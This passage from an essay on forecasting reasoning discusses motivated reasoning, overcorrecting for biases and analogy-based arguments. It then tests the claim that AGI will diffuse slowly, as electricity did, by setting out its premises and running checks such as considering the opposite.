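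Knowledge can even make people's reasoning worse if they use it only against their opponents. In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had people read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants attacked the arguments they disagreed with and readily accepted the others, and those who knew the most about politics did so most strongly. Someone who has learned about biases can likewise accuse a sceptic of exponential growth bias and a worried person of anthropomorphism, without checking their own reasoning for either. A simple safeguard is to check one's own side for each bias first.

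Even honest people can overcorrect for a bias. Someone who knows that a bathroom scale reads too high, but not by how much, might subtract five kilograms when the error is only two. The result is three kilograms too low, which is worse than the original reading. Research on biases usually shows which way people err in a laboratory, but rarely how large the error is in their beliefs about AGI. Millière and Rathkopf similarly warn that people can't become impartial about language models by fighting one bias with another. They recommend experiments instead, such as giving humans and models matched tests.

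PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* presents the motor-racing study as an answer to the worry about overcorrection, because the trained students made better decisions. But the tempting option in that study was always wrong, so a student who had only learned to distrust tempting options would also have done well. A proper test would include cases in which the tempting option was right.

### One claim put through the methods

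Many people believe that AI will diffuse slowly, as electricity did. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Electric motors took about forty years to transform American factories.
2. They took so long mainly because owners had to redesign their factories.
3. Firms will have to reorganise about as much to benefit from AI.
4. They will do so no faster than factory owners did.

The history supports the first two premises, and the third is plausible for many firms. The fourth is the weakest, since an AGI could plan much of the reorganisation itself. The meaning of "AI" may also change within the argument, because the evidence comes from tools that people use and the conclusion may be about AGI.

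Changing the comparison helps to show what an argument by analogy depends on. Someone might expect AI to spread slowly because electricity did. But most American adults owned a smartphone within ten years of the first iPhone. If comparing AI to smartphones instead makes that person expect it to spread quickly, the choice of example was influencing them, because the facts about AI haven't changed. A defender of the original claim could make the good reply that nobody had to reorganise a company to buy a phone. This shows that the argument depends on the need for reorganisation, not on electricity itself.

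A manager who has watched firms take years to adopt new software may expect them to adopt AI slowly too. The debunking argument doesn't undermine this intuition, at least for similar firms. The intuition is a weaker guide to new firms built around AI, or to AI companies. The reversal test doesn't apply because the claim is a prediction, not a judgment that slow adoption is good.

To consider the opposite, someone who expects AGI to spread slowly through the economy could imagine that it spread within three years, and ask what made that possible. Perhaps new firms with no old procedures took customers from established ones, so the established firms' slowness protected nobody. Someone who expects AGI to spread quickly should imagine that it took thirty years, perhaps because customers and courts insisted that a person remain responsible for important decisions.

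Forecasting training would also have people consult the record of several technologies and attach a number and a date to their claims. "Slowly" could mean, for example, that fewer than half of American firms with at least 250 employees will have reorganised a main line of work around AI by 2032. People on both sides could then write down a probability. If they disagreed, they could look for earlier evidence, such as how long the first firms to reorganise take to finish.

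After these checks, the believer is left with the narrower claim that established firms will probably take years to reorganise around AI that their staff use as a tool. The history of electricity gives little reason to extend that claim to AGI.
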